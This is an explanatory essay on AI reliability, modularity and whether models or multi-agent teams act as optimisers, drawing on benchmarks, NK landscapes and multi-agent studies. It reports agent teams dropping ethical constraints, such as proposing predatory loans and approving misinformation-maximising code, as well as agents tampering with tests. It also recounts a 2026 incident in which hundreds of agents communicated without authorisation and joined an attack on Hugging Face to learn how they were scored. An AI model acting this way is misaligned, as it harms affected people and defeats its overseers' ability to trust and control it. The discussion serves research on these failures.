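Even the best models of late 2026 are less dependable than their accuracy on a single try suggests. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in groups of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on one try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated runs and all four versions.

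The figure would have been even lower if errors were independent. A model with 97% accuracy would then have a 78% chance of giving the eight correct answers needed to get all four versions right twice. The models' errors must therefore cluster in certain families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text.

The benchmark also shows that models of different ability can differ almost entirely in consistency. Given four tries, 12 representative models, including cheaper and faster ones, solved 98.5% to 100% of the families, but the share they consistently solved ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. The better models mostly had less variance, whereas in the networks that imitated steepest descent, greater size mainly reduced bias. The selection of prompts partly explains this, because Kelly and colleagues built each family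 from a prompt that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. The scores are therefore a poor guide to how often models fail on ordinary requests.

On METR's longer tasks, success and failure repeat more often. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that 83% of sets of repeated runs had the same outcome every time, compared with the 60% or so expected if the runs were independent. So an agent that fails one of these tasks will often fail the next attempt too, though these figures don't show whether it made the same mistake both times.

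### Separating failure, repetition and endurance

A simple calculation shows how differently the three quantities can change. Suppose a model always fails a share of tasks in the same way because it misunderstands them. On the other tasks, it has a fixed probability at each step of making an error that causes the run to fail. The table compares a small model with two possible larger ones, with each run scored as a success or a failure.

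| Model | Tasks it always fails | Slips per step | Failures on 10-step tasks | Error-incoherence on 10-step tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 1% | 28% | 0.25 | 47 steps |
| Large, with fewer slips | 10% | 0.1% | 11% | 0.08 | 587 steps |
| Large, with fewer misunderstandings | 2% | 0.8% | 10% | 0.73 | 84 steps |

The two large models fail about equally often on short tasks, so a chart of accuracy against size would show almost the same improvement for both. The one with fewer slips can sustain tasks seven times as long, and nearly all its errors recur when the task is run again. The one with fewer misunderstandings can sustain tasks only slightly longer than the small model can, and its errors usually don't recur in another run.

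None of these figures shows that a model has an objective. The model with fewer slips could misunderstand a tenth of its tasks without pursuing an objective in any of them, and its long horizon could come from following instructions reliably. GPT-5's 2,176 additions are an example of this, because the prompt supplied the whole plan. A longer horizon is evidence for an optimiser only if the tasks include obstacles that the model has to get around without being told how.

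## How division into parts changes the answer

An agent can get through a long task without a plan if it can finish one part at a time and keep what it has finished. How well this works depends on the task's modularity, which is how far it divides into parts whose elements interact strongly with each other but weakly with those of other parts. AI systems also have parts. A network may use different patterns of activity for different functions, and a company may put hundreds of agents to work on one project. Simple local searchers can look like a single optimiser when combined, and a group of agents can fail to pursue any common goal even if each agent has clear goals of its own.

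### Two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) told a parable about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus. Their watches have about 1,000 parts each, and customers keep interrupting the work with phone calls. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora makes stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of them into a larger one, and joins ten of those to make the watch. He has to complete 111 assemblies per watch, but when the phone rings he loses only the one he is working on.

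Suppose there is a 1% chance of a call each time either man adds a part. Tempus then finishes about one in 23,000 of the watches he starts, the same rate as for the 1,000-step task discussed earlier. Simon calculated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, a set of notes for a course at MIT, corrects the arithmetic. If p is the chance of an interruption at each part, the expected number of steps to complete an assembly of k parts is

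S_k = [(1 − p)^(−k) − 1] / p.

A ten-part assembly therefore takes about 10.6 steps, so Hora needs 1,174 steps for his 111 assemblies. Tempus needs 2,316,257, about 1,973 times as many. Simon's figure was too high because he counted the work lost per interruption instead of per finished assembly.

While assembling a watch, the watchmaker Hora plans no further ahead than Tempus. Both add the next part and start again when something falls apart. Hora is faster because of how he designed the watch, so speed on a long task is weak evidence that a worker is planning as it goes. A coding agent that saves each piece of work once its tests pass has the same advantage.

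The parable assumes that a finished subassembly stays correct no matter what Hora attaches to it, but in many tasks the best choice for one part depends on the choices made for others.

### The NK model

The NK model makes this dependence adjustable. *On the Fitness Landscape in the NK Model* traces the model to work on evolution by Kauffman, Levin and Weinberger in the late 1980s. A system has N parts, each either 0 or 1. Each part contributes a random amount to the total score, and that amount depends on its own state and the states of K other parts. A local search changes one part at a time and keeps the change if the total rises.

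If K is 0, each part has a better state regardless of the states of the others. The landscape has a single peak, and a local search climbs to it from any starting point and returns to it after any disturbance.

If every part depends on all the others, changing one part replaces every contribution with a new random amount, so each combination has its own independent score. A combination is a local optimum if it beats the N combinations that differ from it by one part, which happens with probability 1/(N + 1). The expected number of local optima is therefore 2^N/(N + 1), or about 49,900 for 20 parts.

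Now divide the 20 parts into four independent blocks of five, so that each part depends only on the other four in its block. A block has 32 combinations and an average of 32/6, or 5.33, local optima. The whole system is at a local optimum when all four blocks are, so it has about 5.33⁴, or 809. Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), in *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*, review the general result, which in Kauffman's notation is

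expected local optima = 2^N / (K + 2)^(N/(K + 1)).

| Arrangement of 20 parts | K | Expected local optima | Trials needed to check everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dependence | 0 | 1 | 40 |
| Four independent blocks of five | 4 | 809 | 128 |
| Every part depends on all others | 19 | 49,900 | 1,048,576 |

The number of local optima falls because each part depends on fewer others, not because the parts are grouped into blocks. *Evolutionary accessibility of random and structured fitness landscapes* (2023) reports a conjecture that, for a given K, no other arrangement has more local optima than separate blocks. Blocks help because a searcher can deal with them one at a time. By trying all 32 combinations in each of the four blocks, it is certain to find the best of more than a million overall combinations in 128 trials.

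Local search also gains from division into blocks. Suppose a climber reaches the best state of a block from half of its starting points, and so gets all four blocks right in one run out of 16. Restarting all 20 parts after every failure takes 16 runs on average. Restarting one block at a time takes an average of two attempts per block, or eight short climbs in total. With 20 blocks, the first method takes about a million runs and the second takes 40 short climbs.

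Local search can look like optimisation when the parts of a problem are nearly independent. To tell the two apart, a tester needs a task whose parts depend on one another. In a program, for example, changing the format in which one file saves data may break the tests until someone also changes the file that reads it. An agent that edits one file at a time, and keeps only edits that pass more tests, will never adopt the new format, however much better it is. An agent that edits both files in one step doesn't have this problem. The tester therefore has to know how much the agent can change in one step, and include dependencies that require larger changes.

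### Dividing a problem in the wrong places

A searcher does not always know how the parts of a problem are grouped. Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004), in *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, simulated a firm with 18 yes-or-no decisions that affected one another, mostly within groups. They had the firm search within divisions finer or coarser than the true groups.

When the division was too coarse, the firm improved slowly and soon settled on an inferior design. When it was too fine, an improvement in one module kept changing what was best for the others, and in the extreme case the firm went in cycles without improving. Dividing too finely did more harm than dividing too coarsely, even when the firm could also recombine modules from different designs. A moderate amount of disturbance between modules helped because it could move the firm off a poor design, much as noise can move a climber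 off the lower of two peaks.

Cycling can happen when two agents each maintain one file of a program that works only if both files use the same format. If one file starts in the old format and the other in the new one, each agent changes its own file to match the other. Because they do this at the same time, the formats swap every round and never match. Each agent's goal is to make the program work, and either could do it alone, but an observer who saw only the results would have no reason to think that either agent had a goal.

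People have the same difficulty. Ethiraj and Levinthal quote a newspaper account of Intel's Itanium chip, on which as many as 500 engineers and software specialists worked in separate groups. Late in the project, small changes that sped up one module kept forcing engineers on other modules to redo their work.

### Parts inside one network

Researchers often look for parts inside a network by checking whether different neurons serve different functions. In many networks, most neurons contribute to several functions at once. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) argue in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* that such a network can still have separate parts. For example, if two neurons have activities x and y, one function might use x + y and another x − y. Switching off either neuron would damage both functions, but removing the sum while preserving the difference would damage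 only the first.

Saha and colleagues trained small recurrent networks on 11 tasks and looked for combinations of neurons that carry out separate functions. They count two functions as separate only if removing one part damages mainly the first function and removing another part damages mainly the second. Two of the tasks were responding in the direction opposite to a signal and judging which of two signals was stronger. For these tasks, dividing one type of network by whole neurons gave a separation score of 0.00, while dividing it by combinations of neurons gave up to 0.47.

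They also found combinations in language models that separated grammar from meaning. In one part of the activity, a sentence's nearest neighbours tended to share its grammatical structure, and in another they tended to be paraphrases of it. This is weaker evidence than the result from the recurrent networks, because they did not remove either part to see what the language model could no longer do.

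Larger language models show some division even among whole neurons. *Pre-carved Niches* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a study by Han and colleagues of six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They identified the 0.1% of neurons that mattered most for each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Two tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0% for tasks from different domains. Interfering with one task's neurons reduced accuracy by 25.9% on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5% on tasks from other domains.

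Li and Li trained a model with 410 million parameters from scratch and examined it after every step to find out when this division forms. They concentrated on two versions of a task that required nouns to agree with words such as "this" and "these". Before any training, the most important neurons for the two versions already overlapped 3.6 times as much as a baseline pair. The overlap then grew in two sudden jumps, one around step 20 and a larger one around step 80. But the shared group's membership kept changing. Only 165 neurons belonged to it at both step 24 and step 80, while 1,124 entered and left at least three times.

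An untrained network has no skills to separate, so the initial overlap must come from its architecture and similarities between the prompts. The later growth appeared only in language tasks, the only kind the model was learning at this stage. Li and Li do not know what triggered the jumps, and most of their evidence comes from closely related tasks in two runs of one small model.

The NK model suggests one reason why training might produce parts. Gradient descent is a local search, and it can more easily improve one function without damaging another if the two have little in common. Li and Li contrast this explanation with the view that the division is an accident of early training, but their results do not show which is right.

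In *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard by asking whether several smaller components with little overlap can replace a classifier without changing its decisions. They test this on inputs close to the boundary between two classes, because two models can have the same overall accuracy and still disagree there. Language models mostly passed, and vision models often failed. The result may not apply to models that write text or act as agents, because a classifier only picks from a fixed list of labels.

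### Functions are not objectives

A network can have separate functions without having separate objectives. For example, a language model may handle grammar and meaning in different parts of its activity and use both to finish the same sentence. A network that divides cleanly into many functions could still be an optimiser with one objective, or it could have no lasting objective at all.

Parts of a system can also favour different actions even when training rewarded only one outcome. In the chess network described earlier, a middle layer found winning sacrifices and later layers replaced them with safer moves. Training had rewarded good chess throughout, so the conflict was between two ways of playing well and does not show that the network had two goals.

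A tester could look for separate objectives by removing a part of a purchasing agent. If the agent starts to misread prices, it has lost a function. If it still compares prices correctly but no longer favours one supplier, the part affected its objective. None of these modularity studies included such a test.

### Teams that drop a constraint

A group of agents is easier to examine than a network, because the parts communicate in messages that people can read. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single models with teams built from the same model. Each team's agents had different roles, communicated with one another and worked towards a shared goal.

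The study used 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with an ethical one. Ten involved a consultancy, whose agents exchanged emails and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these ten tasks on cases in which US federal agencies had taken action against companies. In the other two, a software team built either a system that recommends news articles or one that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis. A project manager divided the work among coding agents, which approved one another's code.

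For the consultancy, another model graded each proposal's business value and its adherence to principles from the published constitution Anthropic uses to train Claude models. The researchers scored the software by running the finished programs. The news system scored well on business if it attracted many views and on ethics if it recommended little misinformation. The hospital system scored well on business if it kept costs down and on ethics if it missed few cases of sepsis.

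Teams of Claude Opus 4.1 had higher business scores and lower ethics scores than single agents on average. In one task, a bank wanted more profit from consumer loans. Shen and colleagues report on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, because it considered this predatory lending, and proposed a financial health programme instead. The team proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them loans that refinanced automatically. The single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 and 0.35.

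Across the consultancy tasks, single agents scored 2.92 points higher for ethics on a scale from 1 to 7. They also refused more often, and a refusal received a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was 2.27 points, or 1.59 standard deviations. Human raters read 74 proposals without knowing their source and found a smaller gap in the same direction, 0.87 standard deviations. The effect is large, but the automatic grader may exaggerate it.

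The transcripts suggest two causes. When a manager divided a task, each agent thought about its own piece and tended to miss constraints that the manager had not written into it. For example, an agent that prepared financial projections did not consider who the loans would harm. On the news task, teams also chose different designs from single agents. Of the 50 single agents, 30 combined a language model with fixed safeguards, such as a filter for sensational headlines, while 37 of the 50 teams relied on a language model alone.

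The second cause was poor coordination. Some agents raised ethical concerns by email, but their colleagues ignored the concerns and later left those agents out of the conversation. In the software team, one coding agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked another to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method but approved the strategy without mentioning that the two conflicted.

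The team may have left out the agents who objected as an optimiser would avoid an obstacle, or because each agent had a habit of writing to colleagues who sent useful replies. A tester could add an agent that declines for an unrelated reason, such as lack of time. If the others stop writing to it just as quickly, this local habit is enough to explain how the team avoided the objections.

The effect also depended on the model. The table shows the difference between a team's score and a single agent's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

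| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.550 | +0.062 | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| News recommendations | +0.087 | +0.098 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.163 | +0.013 | −0.154 | −0.007 |

With the newer model, the ethics gap between single agents and teams nearly closed on the consultancy and hospital tasks. It did not narrow on the news task, where both became more ethical by the same amount. Teams of Claude Sonnet 4 resembled those of Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini showed no general gap. GPT-4.1 had low ethics scores both alone and in teams. GPT-5 mini's teams did worse at business than single agents, partly because the agents could not keep to the required email format. In 90 consultancies of different sizes and structures, the structure made little difference.

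These results show that good behaviour by a single agent does not guarantee good behaviour by a team of its copies. The business goal alone predicts an Opus 4.1 team's proposals better than a single agent's, because the single agent's ethical concerns often overrode that goal. In that limited respect, division made the system more like an optimiser, although no agent in the team had a narrower goal than the single agent did. Shen and colleagues did not change the goal partway through or close off the profitable strategy, so the study cannot show how persistently a team would pursue profit.

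### Central and independent coordination

Whether a team outperforms a single agent depends on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with several kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, task and structure. Every arrangement had the same tools and prompts and a similar computing budget. In an independent team, the agents worked alone and a program joined their answers without comparing them. In a decentralised team, the agents debated, and in a centralised team, one agent assigned the work and checked it. The table shows the change in performance relative to a single agent on four of the six benchmarks.

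| Task | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57% | +74.5% | +80.8% |
| Web research | −35% | +9.2% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | −11% | +5.6% | −1.2% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −70.0% | −41.5% | −50.3% |

The logs suggest that the results differ so much because financial questions are easier to divide than crafting tasks. A financial question often splits into separate inquiries, such as one into company filings and another into news, which agents can carry out at the same time. Crafting an object takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object. In a team, one agent researched the recipe and another checked the inventory, although the agent doing the crafting could have done both almost instantly. Messages between the agents used up a budget that the team needed for reasoning.

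This fits the NK model, in which dividing a problem helps only if the parts have little effect on one another. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Their statistical model picked the best structure for 87% of the held-out combinations but explained only 37% of the variation in scores, so it is better for choosing a structure than for predicting its score.

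Kim and colleagues estimate that independent teams amplified errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralised teams by a factor of 4.4, so central checking seems to contain errors. These estimates come from the agents' logs and measure the extra work that coordination failures created, not how often tasks failed. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

### Larger groups and rival camps

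Agents that share information can also divide into camps. In *Flag Game*, from NTT Research and Harvard, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) gave each agent a small piece of a hidden national flag and asked the group to identify the country. In the experiment on group size, pairs of GPT-4o agents exchanged guesses and reasons. The groups ranged from 4 to 128 agents, according to *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?*, Shaw's account published by NTT Research.

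Average accuracy was highest with 16 agents and fell in larger groups. Agreement on a wrong country, meaning at least 85% of agents chose it, became less common as groups grew. More groups ended up split between two or more countries, each chosen by at least a quarter of the agents. In one example, four agents had too little evidence to identify France, 16 agents agreed on France, and 64 split between France and Peru.

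Pavlova and Tanaka explain the camps with a model in which some agents see a piece that settles the question for them, though a few of these pieces point to the wrong country. Agents with decisive pieces keep their answer, and the others copy what they hear. If a fraction a of all pieces is of a certain kind, the probability that no agent in a group of N has one is (1 − a)^N. Suppose 10% of pieces point decisively to the right country and 2% to a rival.

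| Agents | Nobody has decisive evidence for the truth | Nobody has misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 92% |
| 16 | 19% | 72% |
| 128 | less than 0.001% | 8% |

Agents in small groups often have only one another's guesses to rely on, and a wrong guess can spread by chance. A group of 16 probably includes an agent that knows the answer and none that is firmly wrong. A group of 128 almost always includes agents of both kinds, and each side keeps winning over undecided agents without persuading the other.

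The model explains the camps better than it explains the fall in accuracy. If undecided agents copy both answers equally readily, average accuracy should keep rising with group size. Pavlova and Tanaka reproduce the fall by assuming that undecided agents accept one answer more readily than the other, but they did not measure this bias directly.

Two groups may agree on the same wrong country for different reasons. A tester can distinguish the causes by giving the agents the same pieces again and changing the order in which they talk. If the group reaches a different answer, the first answer probably spread by chance. If it makes the same mistake every time, misleading evidence or a shared bias is more likely. Both kinds of mistake, even the systematic one, can occur when a group's only objective is to name the right country.

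### When parts cancel out and when they add up

The errors of many agents cancel only if they are sufficiently independent. If each agent's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of N agents has variance

σ² [ρ + (1 − ρ)/N].

If agents' errors have a correlation of 0.2, averaging 100 agents reduces the variance to 20.8% of a single agent's, compared with 1% if the errors were independent, and no number of agents can bring it below 20%. Copies of one model share their training, and agents that read the same messages share information, so their errors will often be correlated. Using different models can help. In the Flag Game, mixed groups of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 did better than groups of either model alone. The two models were about equally accurate on their own but made different kinds of mistakes.

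A bias that all the agents share does not cancel, and its effect depends on how the company combines their work. Suppose each agent chooses supplier A 52% of the time and supplier B 48% of the time. Thirty runs of one agent would not reveal this preference. If 10,000 agents each place their own order, A gets about 52% of the orders. If they vote on a single contract, A wins more than 99.99% of the time, so a slight preference in each agent can look like a firm goal of the whole group.

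Selection can make a behaviour consistent across a whole system even when it is rare and random in each agent. If an agent tampers with the tests in 1% of its attempts, a company that runs 500 attempts has a 99.3% chance of getting at least one case of tampering. If the task is too hard to solve honestly and the company keeps whichever attempt passes the most tests, it will nearly always keep a tampered one. A group can also lack a clear goal even when every agent has one, because agents with consistent rankings can produce a cycle when they vote.

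A real incident shows that many agents can act on a similar motive. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises METR and Redwood Research's findings on the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. About 1,200 OpenAI agents communicated without authorisation, and about 700 joined the attack. The most common motive in the agents' reasoning was to learn how their evaluation was scored.

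Agents that are copies of one model may share a motive such as reward-seeking because the model has it, or they may pick it up from one another. A tester can separate these explanations in a safe simulation by running the agents alone, then letting them communicate, and then also selecting among their results. A motive that appears in isolated agents comes from the model. If the same outcome becomes common only once the agents communicate, their messages caused it, and if it becomes common only after selection, the selection rule caused it.

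Even then, a group that sticks to one outcome may not have it as an objective. Pavlova and Tanaka gave one-eighth of the agents in each group an informative piece of the flag, which raised accuracy by 40 percentage points in groups of eight but by only about 17 in groups of 128. The larger groups were harder to correct, although nothing in the game gave them a reason to defend a wrong answer. Blocking a group's usual route to the outcome would help distinguish this inertia from an objective.
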